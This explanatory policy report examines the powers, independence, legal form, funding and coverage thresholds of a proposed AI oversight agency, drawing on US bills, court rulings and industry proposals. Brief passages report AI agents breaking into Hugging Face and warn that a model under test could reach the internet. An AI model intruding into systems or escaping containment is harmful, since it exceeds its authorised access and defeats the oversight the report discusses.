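# The powers an independent AI oversight agency would need over security audits, secure facilities and safety coordination between companies

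## What such an agency is and why these powers are proposed

An independent AI oversight agency is a proposed public body that would supervise the companies building the most capable AI systems without depending on them for money, staff or information. Its advocates would give it some or all of three powers: to audit how well a company protects its systems against theft and misuse, to require that especially dangerous research take place in secure facilities, and to oversee safety coordination, in which competing companies share risk information, test together, or agree to delay or limit a system for safety reasons. As of December 2026, no agency holds all three powers, and most of the current proposals are American.

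A hypothetical example shows how the powers would work together. A company is halfway through training a model that, on the company's own tests, is unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems. The agency's inspectors visit, read the access logs, interview staff and try to break in themselves. They conclude that the defences would stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. The agency orders the company to move the rest of the training to an accredited site with controlled entry, vetted staff and no open connection to outside networks. It then warns the other developers about the weakness, without revealing the company's trade secrets, so that they can check their own systems for it. If those developers want to agree to hold back similar models until they have fixed it, the agency can tell them whether they may do so and on what terms.

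### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A statute has to define this category by a threshold, such as the computing power used in training or the company's revenue. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

Operational security covers the people, procedures, premises and computer defences that protect model weights, research secrets and running models from theft, leaks or misuse. It includes running models because a model can itself be an intruder. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

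Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts agreements and conduct that reduce competition between firms. An arm's-length agency is a public body whose decisions the law protects from influence by the firms it regulates and, as far as the law allows, from day-to-day political direction. In the United States, according to an analysis in Lawfare, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* means that a federal agency regulating AI would have no political independence from the president.

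### The reasoning for each power

The argument for security audits starts from the fact that a developer pays for protection while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose, for illustration, that a stronger defence costs a developer $100 million, spares it $60 million in expected losses, and spares everyone else $300 million. The defence would save society $360 million in expected losses, but the developer would lose $40 million by building it, so it does not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to safety research, where the costs come early and much of the benefit also goes to others. It adds that a single accident on the scale of Three Mile Island could wreck the reputation that the whole industry shares.

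Security differs somewhat from safety research because model weights are also a company's most valuable trade secret, so a developer already has good reason to keep them from rivals. It has much less reason to pay for defences against a state's intelligence service, because most of the harm from a theft by a state would fall on other people.

Competition makes the shortfall worse. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, described how a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who fund its next round of computing. Each company might accept a stricter rule that bound all of them, but none wants to adopt it alone. Thomas's examples are Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing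 ahead", and OpenAI, which cut the time it spent on testing before release.

These two episodes are only anecdotal evidence, and Anthropic's explanation of its retreat is also the one most flattering to the company. But people inside the companies seem to believe that explanation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

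A common rule would help with both problems, but only among the companies it covers. An American rule would not cover developers in China, which is why opponents of a slowdown keep citing them. A security rule would also need inspections, because customers, investors and rivals cannot see how well a company guards its model weights.

Secure facilities answer a different worry, that an ordinary office cannot safely hold some kinds of research. A spy or a disgruntled employee can carry the weights out, and a model under test can get onto the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed sorting AI research into tiers like those for biology laboratories:

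- Companies could carry on with low-risk work undisturbed.
- For medium-risk work they would disclose their plans in confidence, submit to safety tests and outside audits, and keep their weights closed.
- They could carry out the highest-risk training runs only in government-owned data centres with an air gap, a deliberate disconnection from outside networks.

The proposal suggested using the amount of computing in a training run as a rough measure of danger, with a threshold that might have to drop as training became more efficient. Any power to require research to be done at a secure site faces the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which work is dangerous enough before the results are known.

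*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a much stronger espionage case, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Few people outside the labs and the intelligence services could check this, which is a reason to inspect labs before ordering them to move work to secure facilities. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes only that defence and intelligence agencies and government AI testers agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and try them out in a government facility. The argument for making companies move their work is again about competition, because a company that moves voluntarily accepts delays that its rivals avoid.

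The argument about coordination is partly legal. If two rivals agree to release a model six months late, their customers get less for those six months, so the agreement is suspect under competition law even when the motive is good. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risk, and that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even where the benefit is demonstrable. It is hard to establish how often this has happened, since conversations that lawyers prevented leave little trace. Still, Thomas notes that every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members. The legal worry therefore probably deters agreements to delay or withhold a model more than it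 deters sharing information about attacks. Even for sharing information, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can exchange threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents.

### Why the powers go together, and why independence matters

Each power is weak without the others. An audit that finds poor defences can be ignored unless somebody can order a change. Without an audit, the agency would be guessing whether research needed to move to a secure facility. If it restrained one company but not its rivals, it would penalise whichever company it inspected first. When several companies agree to hold back, an outsider has to check that they are all keeping to the agreement and that safety is really the reason for it. The Foundation for American Innovation had already combined outside audits, secured data centres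 and compulsory collaboration on safety in its 2023 plan.

These powers would be dangerous if the agency depended on the companies it oversees. Inspectors who hope to work for a developer, or who rely on it for their tools and data, have a motive to judge its security adequate. An agency close to the largest companies could require a newcomer to move its research to an expensive secure site while finding reasons to exempt the incumbents. It could also use its power over coordination to approve a cartel as a safety measure.

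There are already grounds for worrying about company influence. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented an unpublished federal framework for testing models. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* pointed out that there is no real enforcement if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies. Even the 2023 plan, which called for a project at arm's length from industry, gave companies a role. It would have given leading alignment research organisations, including the major AI companies, significant influence over the project's research priorities, or recruited them to run it, because they had much of the expertise.

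Company leaders accept part of this. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier labs largely set their own rules for frontier risks, and called for mandatory national requirements. OpenAI's blueprint includes a legal duty to secure unreleased weights, yearly independent audits and government evaluation before release. But the government would only recommend mitigations, and the developer would still decide whether to deploy. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the company could deploy without penalty. The disagreement with the companies is therefore mostly about who decides what to do when an inspection finds serious problems.

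### The position in December 2026

The US government tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills pending in Congress that would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, with government power to block dangerous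 models. The companies' commitments under the White House Accord are voluntary, including their promise to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). California and New York have their own frontier safety laws, and the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission binding powers over providers of general-purpose models.

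### The case against a new agency

Many people who take AI risks seriously doubt that a new regulator is the right response. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended in March that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards. The International Center for Law & Economics argues for this approach on the grounds that most harms from AI are familiar ones, such as deception and discrimination, and that agencies like the Federal Trade Commission already enforce laws against them regardless of the technology used. On this view, rules written for one technology tend to forbid useful things and miss harmful ones, and the cost of complying falls hardest on small firms.

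This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that misleads consumers, but less so for stolen weights, where the developer may have deceived nobody. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* searched American law for powers the government could use over frontier models. The more promising ones included emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection authority. The emergency powers belong to the president, so they don't help anyone who wants decisions made independently of politics.

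Liability is the next alternative. If developers had to pay for the damage they caused, they would have their own reasons to take care, and no official would need to understand their systems in advance. Thomas replies that developers will discount the largest risks, because a company that has caused a catastrophe will be unable to pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence of that problem among the major developers. Both can be right, since a large developer can pay for most accidents but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Courts would also struggle to decide whose model was responsible when many interacting AI systems caused harm. Liability looks useful alongside an agency for dealing with ordinary harms, but it looks like a poor substitute for one where the damage is irreversible.

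Private standards and insurance could provide some of the oversight. Insurers have reduced their clients' cyber risk in recent years, though Thomas attributes this largely to basic measures such as prompt software updates and a second login step, which are far from enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. *Governing AI Without Agencies* makes a fuller case for private bodies that write enforceable rules, audit their members and punish violations by withdrawing membership or certification. It identifies antitrust law as the main constraint on such bodies, and because companies cannot exempt themselves from that law, it would be hard to do without the state. Several proposals combine private and government roles, including the industry-funded body under federal oversight that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). Americans for Responsible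 Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) also allows for private verifiers, but only the government would impose binding consequences.

The remaining objection is to the agency itself. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that any office with the power to decide when a model is safe enough to release will probably be captured by industry or used for political purposes. It pointed to the White House's existing evaluation process, under which models had left the market and returned with no public account of what had made them dangerous or safe. Fist and colleagues, who favour government preparation, also warn against building a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. This concern gained weight in November, when the Associated Press reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. But the vetting Cato criticised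 developed under an executive order, without a dedicated regulator or published standards, so declining to create an agency did not prevent it. A statute could deal with the secrecy by requiring published criteria, reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. It would do less about capture, because a few companies would still hold much of the relevant expertise under any design.

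## Keeping the agency independent of the companies and of politics

An oversight agency can lose its independence to the companies it inspects or to the president or minister above it, and a design that protects it from one can leave it vulnerable to the other.

CAISI is vulnerable to political pressure. Congress funds it, so no developer can cut off its money, but it sits in the Commerce Department and the administration decides who runs it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration dropped its first choice of director because that person had done work for Anthropic, and that the replacement resigned after about three months. Excluding someone with ties to a developer can be a sensible precaution or a political veto, and outsiders can't easily tell which this was.

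The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, has the opposite weakness. It is a private non-profit corporation and the president does not appoint its board, but the brokerage firms fund it, and critics say it is too lenient with them. FINRA has nonetheless become the favourite model for AI oversight in Washington, and a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made it look more attractive.

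### Appointment and removal

The United States has traditionally protected regulators by putting several people in charge and making them hard to dismiss. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's proposal from before the ruling, has most of the usual features. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Their terms would end in different years, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. A new president would inherit commissioners chosen by a predecessor, and commissioners from the minority party could see what the majority was doing and object. This works only if commissioners can disagree with the president without losing their jobs.

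The commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to have that security. They served seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these grounds and told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

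Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion starts from the Constitution's grant of executive power to one person, the president. It reasons that the president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that voters can hold the president responsible for them only if the president can dismiss them. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had exempted the FTC from this rule because, in the Court's view then, the agency exercised no executive power. The majority concluded that the FTC does exercise executive power, since it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in-house and sues them in federal court. It overruled what remained of the precedent.

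The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* formally covered only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. An AI agency that wrote binding security rules and required research to move into secure facilities would do the same kind of work as the FTC, so Congress almost certainly could not protect its heads from dismissal.

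However, the majority pointed out that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and it cited an older case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that only tested models and reported to Congress, much as the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, might therefore keep leaders who are protected from removal. But it could not make developers act on its findings, and it might struggle to compel them to give it access.

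On the same day, the Court preserved one exception. In *Trump v. Cook* it ruled five to four that Congress may protect the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from dismissal without cause, and that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond first. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve was the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in the early republic and which operated outside the president's control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers others, though one for AI oversight would be hard to find.

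Congress still has weaker tools. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate approval of nominees, mandatory procedures, quorum rules, and supermajority votes that would need support from at least one member of the minority party. Most of these tools work by stopping the agency from acting. That would help a company facing a politically motivated order, but it would not help the public if a president wanted the agency to leave a favoured company alone. A president could even use a supermajority rule to stop the agency from acting, by firing the minority members whose votes it needed. Mandatory procedures look more promising, because a duty to publish reasons gives a court something to review whether the political pressure was to act or to hold back.

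### Three legal forms

Most proposals for an AI regulator are for either a government agency that regulates directly or a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. FINRA is an SRO under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the power grid, is an SRO under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). British law also allows for a public body that Parliament sets up by statute at arm's length from ministers.

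| | Direct US regulator | Supervised SRO | UK-style statutory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | The president, with Senate consent | The members and the existing board, under rules the supervisor approves | Mostly a minister |
| Who can dismiss them | The president, for any reason | Usually the board itself | A minister, on grounds in the statute |
| Who pays | Congress, or companies through fees that Congress allows | The industry | Often the regulated companies, through fees |
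| Pay | Federal scales, unless Congress allows more | Market rates | Often outside civil-service grades |
| Who has the final say on rules | The agency, subject to the courts | The government supervisor, subject to the courts | The body, within its statute |

A direct regulator is the simplest of these to hold to account, and some people in the industry prefer it. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes building up CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier safety. Both designs would now leave the president in control of the regulator's leadership.

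Courts have made direct regulation harder in other ways. *Governing AI Without Agencies* notes that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that Justice Gorsuch wrote separately in *Slaughter* to ask whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Companies could use that reasoning to challenge a broad grant of power to an AI agency.

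The British form comes closest to what most people mean by an independent regulator. One example is Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety. A minister appoints its chair and other non-executive members but may dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as misbehaviour or unfitness. Regulated companies pay much of its costs through fees, and its staff are not civil servants. Under *Slaughter*, Congress could not copy the dismissal rule for a federal body with binding powers.

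A statute also doesn't keep out all political pressure. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority because they wanted more emphasis on economic growth, and made a former head of Amazon's British business the interim chair. Parliament can also change or abolish any of these bodies by an ordinary majority. Britain's AI Security Institute began inside a government department, without even the limited independence that a statute provides.

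An SRO relies on its private board for protection from politics. The president does not appoint the board and, at least on its advocates' reading of the law, cannot dismiss it. The SRO's government supervisor is no more independent than any other agency. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) names FERC, which supervises the electricity body, among the agencies that may now lose their removal protections. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) considers the board's independence a main attraction of an SRO. He argues that any supervising agency will now follow the party in power, so Congress should choose the supervisor for its expertise and rely on the private board for independence.

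### The proposals for an AI version of FINRA

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026), the first detailed proposal of this kind from a company, proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The FARO could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Google does not say whether independent directors or industry representatives would hold the majority on the board, which matters more than most of the details in the proposal.

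Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed in July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

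Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board, who could dismiss it, or who would decide that the voluntary stage had lasted long enough. On the last point, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety non-profit, told Kahn's readers that he accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but called for a clear route to compulsory rules.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal, the plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. The president had not yet reviewed it, and it was unclear who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do. Thomas accepts that the SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organization but points out that it lacks the expertise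 and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the new body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). By early December, the administration had obtained only the companies' voluntary commitments under the White House Accord.

Thomas's design fills in much of what these plans leave out. Congress would build CAISI's model-testing and coordination work into a supervising agency, separate from the standards institute that now houses CAISI. Every American frontier developer would have to join the SRO, while foreign developers would have to follow its rules without a vote or a board seat. Members would elect the industry directors rather than each holding a seat, so that no single firm could easily push through rules that hurt its rivals. Independent directors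 would outnumber industry directors by two or three, as FINRA's 12 public governors outnumber its 10 from industry. Directors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose new directors, and each candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry directors and a majority of the sitting independents. Suppose a board has 9 industry directors and 12 independents, one of whom retires. The replacement would need at least 5 of the 9 industry votes and 6 of the 11 remaining independent votes. The independents could therefore block a candidate too close to the companies, but 5 industry directors could also block anyone they thought too tough. Over several rounds of appointments, that might fill the independent seats with people the industry finds comfortable.

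The supervisor could veto a new director but would not have to approve one, so it could not leave the board short of members by doing nothing. A politically minded supervisor could still veto candidates until an agreeable one appeared. Requiring it to publish its reasons for each veto would help somewhat.

Thomas also wants the supervisor to be able to demand a rule from the SRO by a deadline and write its own if the SRO fails to respond properly. He expects that an SRO without outside pressure would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. FERC can order the electricity body to propose a standard on a particular matter but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate, whereas the SEC can add to or delete from an SRO's rules.

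### Money, pay and expertise

An agency that relies on Congress for money has to win its budget every year, and a hostile Congress or White House can leave it short of funds. Fees from regulated companies avoid this. ControlAI recommends them and cites the Food and Drug Administration, which charges drug companies. But if the fees came from only a handful of AI developers, each would supply a large share of the budget, and a company that pays a fifth of a regulator's costs will expect the regulator to listen to it.

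Thomas proposes charging the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The SRO would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval, and the statute would fix a minimum and maximum levy as a share of spending on computing. For example, if that spending came to $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $200 million. The minimum would limit how far a hostile supervisor could weaken the SRO by restricting its budget.

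Some of the largest sellers of computing power, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, which limits how much the levy would reduce developers' influence. But a company could not cut the regulator's income by threatening to withhold a contribution, because the law would set the rate and payments would depend on the amount of computing sold.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, goes further and proposes separating the money by purpose. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, but they would not fund the work of defining what counts as "safe" or "tested", and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Each company would also commit money for several years, tied to guaranteed access to its models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This protects against company influence better than Thomas's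 levy does, but the work of setting definitions would need another source of money, and if that were Congress, the political risk would return.

The direct regulator has the most trouble with pay. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, 100 engineers would use up the entire $100 million a year that one 2026 bill would give CAISI, leaving nothing for computing power, secure premises, lawyers or inspectors. CAISI's current $10 million budget would cover only ten engineers.

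The normal federal pay scale tops out at about $200,000, so a civil-service agency could employ five people for the price of one of Thomas's engineers. Some very good people would take a pay cut for public service, but the agency would be recruiting from a much smaller pool. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory exempt a direct regulator from ordinary pay rules, fund it with an industry levy and put industry experts on its technical committees. But he argues that Congress has never combined these measures for a direct regulator, while it has repeatedly done so for SROs. A Congress willing to pass a major AI statute might also be willing to break that habit.

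Even if the agency pays high salaries, where its staff come from and where they go next can compromise its independence. It needs to hire from the companies to get people who know how frontier models work, but if it hires from them freely, it will employ people who have old friends at the companies they inspect, and perhaps shares in them. Thomas proposes a permanent staff that reports to the board, with companies lending employees only to the committees that draft rules. A separate group would carry out inspections and enforcement. Borrowed employees could still write rules that suited their employers, which is one reason the independent majority on the board matters.

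Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a career in itself, with scholarships in return for public service and conflict-of-interest rules, so that a job at the regulator is not merely a step towards one at a developer. A statute could also require inspectors to wait before joining a company they inspected, and new staff to sell their shares in developers. Both rules would make recruitment more expensive, since engineers who give up stock or a year of private-sector pay will want compensation. The $1 million benchmark may therefore be too low for an agency that adopts them.

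The agency also needs to be able to investigate for itself. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers now grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access have reason to avoid offending it. Hassabis proposes that the companies help design the first tests and that the standards body later build its own, keeping them secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. Building these tests would take engineers and computing power, so the agency's budget affects its independence as well as the quality of its work.

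### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, which can happen without bribery. The companies have more staff and better information than the regulator, and they care intensely about each decision, while the public takes little notice. Over time the regulator's staff may come to see problems as the companies do.

FINRA already has the majority of public governors that Thomas recommends, but critics can still fault its record. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, considered its fines so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to attach a warning label to high-risk firms, and in the first year it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms,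 so its count is not disinterested, but a total of zero is still striking.

A majority of independent directors may also erode. Nguyen and colleagues describe "composition drift", in which the conflicts of interest of supposedly public directors change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. They compare industry funding with the system in which companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. (Private auditors whom developers pay directly face a similar conflict.)

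The companies can also influence which issues the regulator looks at. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) draws lessons from financial regulation. Steele accepts that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could have a place in AI regulation but warns against a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at public expense.

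Thomas replies that competitors want their rivals to face scrutiny. A rule costs some developers more than others, so some member will usually gain from strict enforcement. The statute would also oblige the SRO to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for neglect or act against a member directly. The argument about rivalry is plausible for a rule that one developer already follows and another does not. It is much weaker where a lax rule would save every developer money, as is probably the case with expensive defences against foreign intelligence services. In those cases the public has to rely on the independent directors and the supervisor.

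Companies can capture government agencies as well as self-regulatory organizations (SROs). They lobby agencies too, and if the president can dismiss an agency's head, they can gain a lot by lobbying one person, the president. In an SRO, the industry exerts its influence through the board, where legislators can at least set its share of the votes by statute.

### How much power a private body may hold

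Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution bars Congress from giving private parties coercive government power unless public officials keep ultimate control. A self-regulatory organization's rules therefore cannot take effect without government approval, and some courts have indicated that the supervising agency must also be able to edit them.

Enforcement raises the same problem. The Cato Institute cites *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, where a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the merits. Expulsion would have forced the firm out of the securities business. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would hold comparable power, and its decisions would need similar review. Litigants have raised related objections to the private authority that Congress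 created for horse racing.

Morgan (2026) makes a broader objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, arguing that FINRA is unlawful because it enforces federal law without any officer appointed as the Constitution requires. An AI version, he argues, would be unlawful for the same reason. This is still an advocate's position, and Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, is making the argument in a pending court case. If the argument succeeded, it would threaten the whole SRO model.

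Courts might also treat a supposedly private board as part of the government. Google's list of models includes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that oversees auditors and has members appointed by the SEC. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated those members as government officers and struck down the double layer of protection that kept the president from removing them. The more the government takes part in choosing an AI board, the more that board resembles the accounting board. Thomas suggests that the statute might name the first independent directors, which would solve a practical problem but could weaken the claim that the president cannot dismiss them.

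Thomas's main reply is to give the supervisor the powers that courts require and restrict how it uses them. Every rule would need the supervisor's approval, but the supervisor could edit rules only within the SRO's defined subjects. It would have to give reasons, and a court could settle disputes. This may well satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but it reduces the independence that made the SRO attractive after *Slaughter*, because the president could at any time dismiss the official who has the final say over the rules.

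The history of securities regulation suggests that a government agency supervising an industry's self-regulation would gain power over time. In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in if needed. In 1975, after gaps appeared in how the exchanges did this, Congress gave the SEC much more control. The Cato Institute considers some of that increase justified, but it expects a single powerful self-regulatory body for AI to come under growing federal control too, until the government in effect runs it.

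It instead proposes a set of specialised private evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the field. For example, one for cyber risks would be under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks would be under the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common minimum standards. The evaluators could test, audit and recommend, but any decision to compel disclosure, impose a penalty or suspend a model would come from a federal agency or take effect only after prompt agency review.

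This arrangement would be easier to defend in court, but it would spread responsibility for one model across several bodies, and developers might look for the most lenient one. If an evaluator found something dangerous, an official whom the president could dismiss would decide what to do. The evaluator's independence would still be valuable if the statute let it publish its conclusions, because the official could then overrule them only in public. Under Google's plan, the regulator would receive all final audit reports in confidence.

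## Deciding which companies are covered and what law to use

An agency can inspect a company only if a law covers that company. Legislators can decide which companies to cover based on the computing power used to develop a model, the developer's size, or what the model can do in tests. The agency also needs legal authority to act on what it finds. In June 2026 the US government had no statute written for this purpose, so it improvised with export controls.

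### Computing power

The main American bills use computing power as their first test for coverage. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July as H.R. 9925. It would cover general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) uses the same threshold for AI systems of any kind.

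This measure has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, so the agency can hear about a model before there is anything to steal. The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

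6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 4 per cent below the threshold. The same model trained on 42 trillion tokens would be above it, although nobody could tell the two versions apart by using them.

The FRONTIER Act also counts the computing a developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Another 5 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total in the example to 1.01 × 10²⁶, enough for coverage. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill refers only to the computing used to train the system, so people could disagree about what counts as training.

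A company that wanted to stay below the computing threshold would have better options than stopping training early. It could use a more efficient training method, or train a small model on the answers of a rival's larger one. It could also let the finished model work for longer on each problem, since neither bill counts the computing used after training. Companies ordinarily do all of these things to save money, so an agency would struggle to tell when one was doing them to avoid the law.

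A fixed computing threshold also becomes less accurate as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need a quarter of that in two years, and neither bill would cover it. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary in the Commerce Department would review the coverage thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but only Congress could lower them. Yet the bill directs the under secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which will usually be a reason to lower the thresholds. The one-way rule protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but it seems a poor tradeoff if dangerous abilities keep getting cheaper to develop.

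### Company size, tested ability and designation

The FRONTIER Act uses money to decide how much a covered developer must do. Any company that has started to train a model above the line would have to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about serious incidents. It would owe more if, with its affiliates, it passed both of these tests over the previous three years:

- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
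- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a verification organisation that the government has licensed.

Financial accounts are harder to rearrange than training runs, and counting affiliates stops a rich company from putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But because a developer has to meet both tests, a laboratory that spent $12 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no need for a framework or an auditor, even if it was keeping a very powerful model to itself. An agency worried about theft should care more about what a company has built than about whether it has customers. Requiring a developer to meet only one of the tests would fix this.

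The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no financial test for coverage. It covers anyone who designs, owns or "substantially modifies" a system above the bill's threshold, which could include a university group that adapts a large model with public weights.

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to measure its danger. A small model trained on genetic data with far less than 10²⁶ operations might help someone make a pathogen. The FRONTIER Act would exclude that model both for being too small and for not being general-purpose. But an agency can't test a model without access to it, so it would need some power over the developer before it knew whether the developer was covered. Testing also comes late for security, because a model's weights must exist before it can be tested, and by then a spy can copy them.

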